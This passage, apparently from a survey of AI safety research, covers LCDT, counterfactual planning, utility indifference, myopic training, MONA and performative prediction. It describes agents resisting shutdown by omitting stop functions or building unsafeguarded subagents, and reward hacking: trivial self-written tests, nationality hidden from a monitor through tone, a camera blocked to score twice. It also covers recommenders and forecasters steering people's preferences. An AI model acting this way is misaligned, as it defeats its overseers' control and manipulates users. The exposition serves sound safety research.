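Their main test is a game of iterated imitation. In each round, the agent tries to choose the same action as a person. Suppose there are ten rounds with two actions each. In the first nine, the agent knows what the person will choose and earns 1 for a match. In the last round, a match earns 100, and the person copies the agent if it failed to match in all nine earlier rounds, but otherwise chooses at random. Matching from the start earns 9 + 50 = 59 on average, while failing nine times on purpose earns 100. An ordinary causal agent therefore fails on purpose to gain control over what the person does in the last round.

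An LCDT agent cuts the arrows in its causal model from its earlier answers to the person's last choice. If its prior makes both actions equally likely in each round, it calculates that the person will copy it with probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, whatever it answers. Because this probability is the same for every option, it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent therefore matches the person in the first nine rounds and earns 59 on average.

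The same cut prevents the agent from seeking cooperation when it needs it. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a person to open a door. Suppose that a robot gains 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.1 for asking, and that the person opens the door with probability 0.95 if the robot asks and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the robot's prior probability of asking is close to zero, it calculates that the door has about a 0.2 chance of opening in either case. It therefore expects about 1.9 points from asking and 2.0 from staying silent, so it stays silent, although asking would actually yield 9.4 on average.

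A recommender that aims for clicks has the same problem, because each click is a decision by the user. LCDT cuts the arrow from posts to clicks, so cats and pandas score the same. The recommender could still use clicks *predicted* from the user's original opinions, since a prediction is not another agent's decision. In a comment on the proposal, Koen Holtman applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where an LCDT agent rewarded by a person would be indifferent between all its options, but one rewarded by a sensor could perform well.

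Hubinger and Shimi's answer is to use LCDT agents as imitators. Their preferred target is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who have the same kind of help. The imitator is scored on how well its output matches what HCH would say, and it can improve its score without influencing anyone. It can even ask for the door if the person would have done so.

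The imitator adds no deception of its own but will reproduce any deception in what it imitates. One critic objected that this moves most of the problem into the simulation. The critic added that a detailed simulation of people would probably contain parts that count as agents, so the LCDT agent would ignore its influence on those parts and misjudge how to improve the simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a concern. He thought it might be safer to simulate people without creating agents inside the machine, but said this might be impossible to do efficiently.

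### What counts as a decision-maker

All of LCDT's guarantees depend on a causal graph that labels the decision-makers correctly. Labelling them is easy in a hand-drawn graph, but as Holtman noted, a single node in a learned model may cover vases, conveyor belts and people together, and designers would first have to split it.

Hubinger and Shimi hope that a capable model will learn the concept of an agent on its own, as a language model may do because so many texts rely on it. They also suggest training the system to imitate how people attribute agency. People tend to see agents where there are none, so the system would err on the side of caution by labelling too many things as agents. Holtman added that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation. This protection would cover only the people whom the model labels as agents.

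A model can also represent a person correctly but describe them as a mechanism, without labelling them an agent. One reader imagined an LCDT agent reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that certain inputs to some "deterministic biological neural nets" produce useful results. The LCDT agent would then be free to deceive that person. The reply was that a true LCDT agent would recognise that it had split an agent into parts, and would still treat the whole as beyond its influence. The reply describes what designers want but gives no method for achieving it. Optimisation may even favour models with fewer labels, because they leave the agent more ways to raise its score.

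The agent can also leave a person's decision alone and change what the decision does. Suppose someone is about to press button A, and the agent rewires the buttons so that A now has B's effect. The rule does not prevent this, because no arrow runs from the rewiring to the person's choice. The defence was that the agent's calculation gives it no reason to hide the rewiring, so engineers should notice it in training and correct it. The critic who raised the case agreed that the agent would not hide the rewiring, but pointed out that it has no reason to reveal it either. If engineers remove each trick they notice, the ones they miss will remain.

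The same critic described an agent deciding whether to burn a person's kite while the person is flying it. Because the link is cut, the person's decisions stay the same even if the kite burns, so the agent's model then contains someone steering a kite that no longer exists. Holtman compared this to a person miming with a loose string. He thought the model would still score every action, although the scores might be strange.

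Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because it arises only at the moment of choice and does not affect what the agent learns. But it also means that an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their decisions in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that the rule was meant only to make an agent behave as badly in training as it would after release, so that engineers can see and correct the fault, and was never supposed to make the agent benevolent.

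LCDT also does not rule out long-term plans. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by laying a factory's foundations today and gains 10 by finishing the factory tomorrow. The agent calculates as if it can't influence tomorrow's decision, but it may assign a prior probability *q* to finishing the factory. Laying the foundations then scores 10*q* − 1, so the agent starts work whenever *q* is above 0.1. The plan doesn't require influencing any decision-maker, because the foundations will still be there for the agent's later self to build on.

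Designers could prevent this by giving the agent a prior under which it does nothing after the present step. A reader objected that such an agent would never stop to gather information or think a problem through, since these help only if it acts on the results later. Shimi replied that an LCDT agent can still work through a problem when it simulates another system that does so. He conceded that the objection holds for agents that solve problems directly, and said he did not know how to decide where the prior should come from.

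### Planning in an altered world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) makes the edit in a separate copy of the agent's model. A learning system models the real world as accurately as it can. Designers then specify changes that turn a copy of this model into a *planning world*. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Holtman regards LCDT as one case of this approach.

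His version of the stop button stops the agent in the real world but has no effect in the planning world. The agent may forecast that someone will press the button, but because it keeps working afterwards in the planning world, it has no direct reason to use resources to prevent the press.

Another example is a terminal through which people can send the agent a better reward function. The agent can make ten paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step. If the agent models the terminal accurately, it enters the huge function, and even a 1% chance of beating its operators would justify fighting them. In Holtman's planning world, the agent scores all future steps by its current reward function, whatever arrives at the terminal later, so it would lose ten paperclips and gain nothing by entering the huge function.

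Holtman points out that this makes the agent indifferent to the terminal's *signal* but not to the terminal itself, which it might melt down to make paperclips. He suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap metal nearby.

People are a harder problem because the agent may find that it could get more paperclips by threatening them, and that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. The people in the planning world also have no working terminal, and in Holtman's earlier simulations they sometimes ended up attacking the agent. The agent plans for such a conflict, which affects what it does in the real world.

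These problems arise because Holtman leaves people's responses largely unchanged. His edits change the software that controls the agent, so they don't produce phantom kites, and the agent can still ask someone to open a door. For the same reason, it can still gain by persuading or frightening people in ways unrelated to the terminal. LCDT removes those gains, but it also removes the agent's ability to cooperate.

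### Whether the agent would keep its rule

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build other agents, may not keep the decision rule it started with. In Arbital's example, programmers add a shutdown function to an agent that still searches for ways to make paperclips. If the agent understands that the function will reduce the number of paperclips, it has a reason to delete the function. A decision rule is safe from this only if the agent, judging by that rule, would not choose to replace it. Researchers call such a rule *reflectively stable*.

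Armstrong thought that an indifferent agent would normally replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, unless something made indifference a disadvantage. But he warned that this was not guaranteed. The agent might, for example, value betrayal more in situations that the adjustment does not cover.

Soares and colleagues showed that the problem is worse for successors. They imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery. Suppose that leaving out the stop function saves the agent a little time, worth 0.01, but makes the machines run on after a shutdown, with a cost of a million:

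| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction *f* | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop function | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Without stop function | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

The correction compensates the agent for the entire disaster, so the agent leaves out the stop function to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain and however large the disaster. They consider this harder to fix than the coin problem because the compensation is central to the method.

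Later work confirms the weakness. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference keeps an agent under control, but these require that the agent can still obey a shutdown instruction whatever it did earlier. It notes that indifferent agents do not prepare for such instructions and may build subagents that ignore them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, which compensates the agent only once it reaches a state where someone can press the button. That agent can still have a reason to avoid such states or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

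The case for stability is stronger for LCDT. The agent also treats its own later decisions as beyond its influence, so rewriting its code appears to achieve nothing. Hubinger and Shimi expect it to leave the code alone because that takes the least effort. This depends on cutting the links before the first decision-maker on each path. When they tried a version that cuts them only after that point, it modified itself in all but one of the test problems that allowed self-modification.

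A commenter doubted that the cuts would last in an agent clever enough to learn causal models, because it would also work out that the missing arrows belong there. Hubinger answered that the agent can know this without acting on it. The rule describes what the agent gives weight to, so a more accurate belief would not change its choices. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone would break the rule.

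It does not show that the agent would protect the rule, however, because the agent would be just as indifferent to losing it. In the discussion of LCDT, one reader suggested that an agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it calculates that its later self would act the same way regardless. By the same reasoning, it would delete the LCDT code if that freed a little space. It also would not take care to avoid creating other agents that lack the rule, because it ignores what they would do. The reader concluded that an agent seems unable to reliably avoid creating something if it is completely indifferent to its influence on that thing.

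Taylor looked for variants of the Olah and Taylor rule under which the agent would not go on making paperclips after a press, but could not find a reflectively stable one. The coin game illustrates one way a variant can fail. Suppose the agent can update its probability of a press when it sees the coin. It will then make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for a real average of 2.5. But before the coin lands, the agent still treats the press as independent of the coin. It therefore calculates that its later self will make the right object only half the time and score 1.25, while always making a paperclip would score 1.5. The agent would give up as much as 0.25 to stop its later self from updating.

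Holtman rejects the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must develop an incentive to disable its stop button. The argument assumes that the real agent maximises the reward function, but only the agent in the planning world does that, and the button does nothing in that world. The real agent could still damage the button for an unrelated reason, because of an error in its model, or by accident while trying random actions. Holtman does not think any technique can reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several independent safeguards.

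Holtman's design also leaves the problem of subagents unsolved. The agent would build a subagent to raise its reward in the planning world, where safeguards are useless, so it would have no reason to include them. Holtman adds an automatic stop that triggers when the agent's expected utility exceeds a limit, since a rapid rise suggests that the agent has become too powerful. This can stop the agent before it finishes building a powerful subagent. But if expected utility passes the limit only after the subagent has started, the main agent stops and the subagent continues.

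## Short planning horizons and the incentives they hide

Designers of a myopic agent optimise it only for the immediate result of each action, so it gains nothing from changing a person now for a later benefit. In reinforcement learning, they do this by setting the discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count, to zero. This approach doesn't require a list of delicate variables, as path-specific objectives do, or a list of agents, as LCDT (the rule that ignores influence on other decision-makers) does.

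Suppose the recommender in the cat and panda example picks one post at a time and scores it by the chance of a click on that post alone. A cat post scores 0.5 and a first panda post scores 0.4, so the recommender shows a cat every time. Its model may forecast that a panda click would turn the user into a panda fan, but the fan's later clicks don't count toward the score. If a user is already a panda fan on arrival, a panda post scores 1 and the recommender shows it.

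### What a short horizon leaves untouched

The protection depends on the length of a step. If the recommender chooses all five posts in advance, the whole session is one action. Five panda posts then score 2.0 and five cat posts score 0.97, so even a myopic recommender shows pandas.

Influencing people can also benefit an agent within a single short step. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger considers an agent that seeks its supervisor's approval and plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda will be persuaded to approve, while one who doesn't read it can't predict well how the novel would affect its readers. If supervisors reject whatever they can't judge, the agent can do only things that are easy to explain and bring quick benefits.

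A short horizon doesn't prevent side effects either. Suppose, as before, that users grow bored and click the fifth cat post in a row with probability only 0.2. The myopic recommender then shows a panda as its fifth post, because the panda's score of 0.4 is now higher. If the user clicks and becomes a fan, the recommender shows pandas from then on. It benefits from a new taste that it caused without aiming to.

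### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ask whether training on short horizons produces agents that behave myopically. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender can change who uses the service, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or it can change what the remaining users like. Such shifts can be good. A system that warns drivers of collisions makes its own predictions come true less often, as its designers intend.

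An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away. A myopic training method may hide this incentive because it doesn't expose the recommender to the effect of its choices on who comes back. Even if another method reveals the incentive, the recommender may not pursue it because it can't learn which posts make people leave.

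This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If a recommender doesn't change its users' preferences, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or it may not yet be skilled enough to act on that incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive once it is revealed.

### A forecast that is wrong on purpose

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step and is penalised by the square of each error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

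Suppose each number has a variance of 1, so that honest predictions give a total squared error of 2 per step on average. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average squared error of about 1.25 on it and none on the first. The deliberately wrong forecast adds 0.25 to the current error and removes 1 from the error at the next step. A learner that considers only the current error should ignore that later reduction.

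### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting now earns it 0.5 more than cooperating. But a learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating therefore gives up reward now to improve the learner's own situation later. A myopic recommender is not supposed to do this with its users, so a learner has to defect to pass the test.

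The learner's policy is a single adjustable number that determines its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with a discount rate of zero, so only the current reward counted. Plain training passed both tests, with almost no wrong forecasts and almost no cooperation.

### How an outer loop selects for influence

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, an outer loop ranks them by performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The inner training stays myopic, and the ranking uses only each learner's result at the last step of the interval.

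To see why this matters, let *c* be a learner's probability of cooperating, and let *p* be 1 if it cooperated last time and 0 if it defected. Its expected reward now is

- *p* − *c*/2 − 1/2.

Inner training treats *p* as given, so the best value of *c* is 0. But by the end of an interval, the learner has been living with its own earlier choices, and *p* is on average equal to *c*. The outer loop therefore compares learners by

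- *c* − *c*/2 − 1/2 = (*c* − 1)/2,

which is highest when *c* is 1. The selection then works as follows:

1. Random starting values make some learners more cooperative than others.
2. During the interval, inner training pushes each of them towards defection.
3. At the end, a learner that cooperates 80% of the time earns −0.1 on average, and one that cooperates 20% of the time earns −0.4.
4. The outer loop overwrites the less cooperative learner with a copy of the more cooperative one.
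5. If it does this often enough to outpace the inner training, cooperation persists in the population.

No learner ever received a reward for the later benefits of cooperating, but the outer loop kept the learners that happened to create good conditions for themselves. The same process favours wrong forecasts in the prediction test, because a learner that has been predicting 0.6 for the second number ends the interval with a smaller total error than one that has been predicting that number as accurately as it can.

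Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. The learners often failed when the population was large and the intervals were short. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner before inner training removes its cooperation.

Failures occurred even when the outer loop acted after every step, so that it looked no further ahead than the learners. In an example adapted from theirs, five learners are cooperating and earning 0 when the first switches to defection. It earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over the second learner. At the next step, the second learner earns 0.5, but the first now faces its own earlier defection and earns −0.5. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing defectors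 with copies of cooperators. Two steps after that, everyone is cooperating again.

A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in a good position, and the outer loop exploits this correlation. Krueger and colleagues tested separately whether a longer horizon and this correlation could each cause failures. They first replaced the outer loop with one that maximises total reward over the interval, which produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

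One experiment tested the correlation alone by using Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat its actions mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. The averages can then end up close together.

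In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and the pattern lasted when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. This happened only when the learner started with an invented memory of defecting after a defection and its first round was set to follow a cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary myopic learners will fail without such a setup, but it shows that a discount rate of zero doesn't guarantee they won't.

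A more sophisticated agent might reach a similar result by reasoning. Hubinger imagines a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But if it believes that its predecessor reasons exactly as it does, it may take its own refraining as a sign that the predecessor refrained too, which would leave it with 0 points instead of −9. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in can also refrain. Suppose pressing loses 10 points in every episode after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past the thousandth, the expected loss exceeds the 1 point it would gain.

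Hubinger concludes that myopic training and myopic thinking are different things, and that nobody yet has a precise account of the latter.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to counter the outer loop. It rotates the learners through the copies of the environment in a fixed order, so that a different learner takes over each copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then gives up some of its own reward, but its successor in that copy gets the benefit. In the formula above, *p* now depends on another learner's behaviour, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's own ranking. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, the outer loop makes its selection before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

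In both tests, context swapping reduced the failures to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner trained with context swapping cooperated more than half the time.

The method was much less successful in the recommender simulation described earlier. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user usually dominated. The extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above about 60%. Below that, population-based training changed users less than plain training. This suggests a learner has to be fairly good at its task before selection can favour its influence on users, so tests on weak systems could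 miss the problem.

Context swapping barely affected these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it suits this setting badly because the copies drift apart. A learner moved to another copy then meets users with different tastes and has to learn again. In the later experiments on path-specific objectives, context swapping eventually increased the drift.

### Outer loops in ordinary companies

A company can have an outer loop without using population-based training. Suppose its engineers train two recommenders to predict the next click. Version A estimates the chances correctly and shows cats. Version B shows pandas because a small error makes it overrate them. The company gives each version 10,000 new users. On the first post, version A gets about 5,000 clicks and version B about 4,000. Over five posts, version A gets about 9,700 and version B 20,000, because the users who click the first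 panda become fans. If the company keeps the version with more clicks per session, it selects version B because B changed users' taste, although neither version was trained to change it.

Comparing versions by retention, the share of users still active after some months, captures effects over an even longer period. It would reward a recommender for making people fond of things it can easily supply. A chatbot company would create the same kind of pressure if it released whichever trained version led the most trial users to renew their subscriptions. So would engineers who adjusted a system by hand every month and kept the changes that raised usage. The pressure would exist even if the people choosing a version didn't know why it did better.

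The company could instead compare versions by the first post they show to new users, in which case version A wins. Or it could apply context swapping by assigning each user to a random version every day, so that version A would also benefit from the panda fans that version B creates. Giving up the long-run retention figure removes the unwanted incentive, but retention also rises when a service is good, and neither comparison would show which version people come back for.

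The strength of this effect on real platforms is still unknown. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users into their simulation. Their results show that selection can speed up such changes, but not how much of the change in real users' tastes comes from selection.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

A strictly myopic agent is useless for many tasks because it won't, for example, lay the foundations of a factory that pays off only later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the method that gives *MONA* its name, is meant to restore planning without restoring the incentive to manipulate. Sebastian Farquhar, who had worked on path-specific objectives, developed it with six colleagues at Google DeepMind. Filan (2025), who interviewed one of them, describes it as myopically optimising actions against a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good.

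At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

- *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action will help later. Training never adds rewards from later steps. The agent can therefore learn to lay foundations if the overseer sees the point of them, but it has no incentive to carry out a plan whose benefits only the agent foresees.

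The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that takes two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Turning a user into a panda fan and then showing more pandas is one example. *MONA* treats the redesigned recommender, which predicts clicks from a user's original opinions, as a special case of the method in which approval entirely replaces the actual clicks.

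### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar's team compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both used the same rewards at each step, but the latter also credited earlier actions with later rewards. In each environment, an early action could make a later reward easier to get, though none of the environments involved a person's preferences.

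In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The myopic learner wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on the tests the agents had written, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

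In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then approved or rejected the loan from its summary alone. By construction, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

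The myopic learner scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary learner scored close to 1 without triggering the monitor, because it had learned to express nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, whom the data favoured. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply, but the myopic learner's did not. They also once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary learner still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

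The third environment was a small grid in which the agent had up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box fall in. The agent earned 1 per box, so it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the following rates from the data that the researchers had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |
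|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Myopic, with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The researchers also started the myopic training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. Its good behaviour therefore doesn't depend on never having discovered that it could block the camera. When the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps, it blocked the camera more often.

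### What the agent gives up

The method loses good plans that the overseer can't understand, along with the bad ones. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Under the method's assumptions, if approval accurately measures how well the overseer's own policy would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as that policy. An agent trained on the full sum of rewards can do better still by that measure. In 2025, the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of that time but recommended it for future systems whose plans people might be unable to check.

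The agent can still cheat within one step. In the programming environment, it sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate and too small to do serious harm, which is hard to do for a system that talks to people.

A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less manipulation. An action that looks good immediately may happen to set up a long-term trick, which the agent can then exploit. The researchers' post on *MONA* adds that an agent might have goals that differ from its reward, and might choose an action that commits its later selves to those goals. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but doesn't rule it out.

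### Whose forecast counts

Because the agent's foresight comes from approval, the designers have to decide how the overseer forms it. *MONA* lists six options, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves | excludes plans they could not carry out |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues | excludes plans they do not understand |
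| Ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | the forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finish the task themselves in a simulator | the agent can nudge them into completing the trick |
| Let the agent finish in a simulator | nearly the same incentives as ordinary learning |
| Watch what happens in the real world | the same as ordinary learning |

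Farquhar's team demonstrated the danger of nudging in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and based approval on the copy's decision, rather than on whether an overseer thought the summary seemed good. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. Of all their experiments, this one most resembles manipulating a person, because the agent gained by swaying another decision-maker within a single step.

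Accurate foresight can cause the same problem in the cat and panda example. Suppose the overseer approves posts according to the later clicks they make possible, and forecasts these perfectly. A first panda post then scores 0.4 for the immediate click plus 0.4 × 4 for the four later clicks of a new fan, which is 2.0. A cat post scores 0.5 plus 0.5 × 1.6, which is 1.3. The 1.6 is the expected number of clicks from the best continuation, four pandas. The agent optimises one step at a time and still shows pandas. This follows from a theorem in *MONA* that ideal foresight about a reward makes the myopic agent optimal for that reward. If the reward is clicks, the overseer has to leave out the clicks that come from changed opinions, or the agent will give weight to them.

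For recommenders, Heath similarly says the main difficulty is building an approval signal that measures real value to the user instead of engagement. One reader of the researchers' post suggested that such a signal could also fail if the agent learns to please the overseer without doing anything useful. Another replied that it is easier to fool a person about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. The researchers' own tests of poor foresight were fairly encouraging. When they added random errors to the approval in the grid, the agent performed the task less reliably, but even with large errors, at least one planning horizon gave good results without cheating.

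Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones, which an agent can learn to exploit. Heath therefore tried overseers that had learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of cheating, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

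This run used 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Heath also ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training could teach it to do the task properly, or to find its overseer's errors.

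## Forecasters whose forecasts change what people do

Designers might prefer a system that only makes forecasts, since both actions and approval can reward influence over people. A system that only answers questions, known as an oracle, still affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a loan applicant whom its model rates as likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Other examples include traffic forecasts, which change the routes drivers take, and recommendations, which shape people's preferences.

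### A false forecast that scores better

Suppose a website tells a user the probability *q* that they will be a panda fan by the end of the month. People tend to try what they expect to like, so the user becomes a fan with probability *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*. The site scores its forecaster by squared error, which is (1 − *q*)² if the user becomes a fan and *q*² if not. The expected error is

- *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = 0.2 + 0.1*q*.

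A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after the user has read it. Here that requires *q* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*, so the only self-consistent forecast is *q* = 0.4, with an expected error of 0.24. The expected error is lowest, at 0.20, when *q* = 0, but that forecast is false because a user who reads it still becomes a fan with probability 0.2.

We can see why the false forecast scores better by splitting the error into two parts. The first, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how unpredictable the event is. The second, (*q* − *p*)², is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability.

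| Published forecast | True probability | Unpredictability | Squared gap | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The false forecast loses 0.04 by being wrong but gains 0.08 by making the user easier to predict. Russell has the same worry about recommenders, but this system's only task is to be accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme case of a dead person, who is much more predictable than a live one.

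Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards that a forecast can meet. Let L(*r*, *p*) be the expected error of a forecast *r* when the event has probability *p*, and let *p*(*q*) be the probability after the site publishes *q*. Then

- *q* is *performatively stable* if no other forecast *r* has a lower L(*r*, *p*(*q*));
- *q* is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast *r* has a lower L(*r*, *p*(*r*)).

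For stability, we compare every alternative in the world that *q* has produced. For optimality, each alternative produces its own world. In the example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal. ("Stable" in this sense doesn't mean that users' tastes are safe from accidental harm.)

A forecaster that ignores its influence settles at 0.4. If it starts at 0, 20% of users become fans in the first month. After retraining on that result, it forecasts 0.2, and 30% become fans. The next forecasts are 0.3 and 0.35, and the distance to 0.4 halves each month. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the error measure is suitably curved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the forecast. Otherwise it can fail to converge.

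A more capable forecaster could model the user's reaction and work out 0.4 immediately. It would use its knowledge of its own influence to get the answer right. Another answer would make the user more predictable, but the forecaster would give that no weight. A forecaster that optimises *through* its influence moves to 0 instead.

In other cases such a forecaster exaggerates. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast of heads is 75%, but the optimal forecast is 83%, which makes heads come up about 77% of the time.

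### Several forecasts that would all come true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. Their main example has three honest answers. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast *q*, the probability of a run is

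- *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

This equals *q* at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it.

If the newspaper retrains its forecaster on past outcomes, the starting forecast determines where later forecasts settle, regardless of whether a bank run is bad. A starting forecast of 50% makes the probability of a run 47.6%, and later forecasts keep falling towards 10%. A starting forecast of 70% makes the probability 71.8%, and later forecasts rise towards 90%.

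Choosing the honest forecast with the smallest expected squared error doesn't settle the choice either. It rules out 60%, which has an expected error of 0.24, but 10% and 90% tie at 0.09. If the forecaster doesn't have to be honest, it minimises its expected error by announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability 94.6%, and the expected error falls to 0.054.

A harmful forecast can also pass an audit of its accuracy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that nobody can use the data a performatively stable predictor induces to refute its optimality. If the newspaper forecasts a 90% chance of a run for each of ten such banks and nine suffer runs, its forecasts look well calibrated. Forecasts of taste can work the same way. A teenager might come to love a political channel if told that people like them do, and ignore it if told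 that they don't. Either forecast would come true if the teenager heard it, so choosing between them requires a view about which tastes the teenager should have.

### Predict-O-Matic

Whether a real system would steer people in this way depends on how its designers train it. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine to forecast everything, and an intern worries that it will shape the world through self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer replies that training only adjusts the machine to fit what it observes. Other characters compare the machine's parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by betting on an event and then causing it.

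The panda website shows how both sides can be right. If engineers correct the forecaster towards last month's outcomes, its forecast moves away from 0 and settles at 0.4, as the engineer in the story would expect. But if an outer loop gives two forecasters separate groups of users and keeps the one with the smaller error, it will select a forecaster that publishes 0 over one that publishes 0.4.

If engineers test the forecasters on the same users, a more predictable user helps all of them equally. When the site publishes 0, users become fans with probability 0.2, so forecasts of 0 and 0.4 are both off by 0.2, and an unpublished forecast of 0.2 is more accurate than either.

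The traders' trick can still work, because it relies on information the others lack. Suppose one part of the machine words today's forecast to start a craze for red pandas next week. That part can predict the craze better than the others, so training that favours accurate parts will increase its influence.

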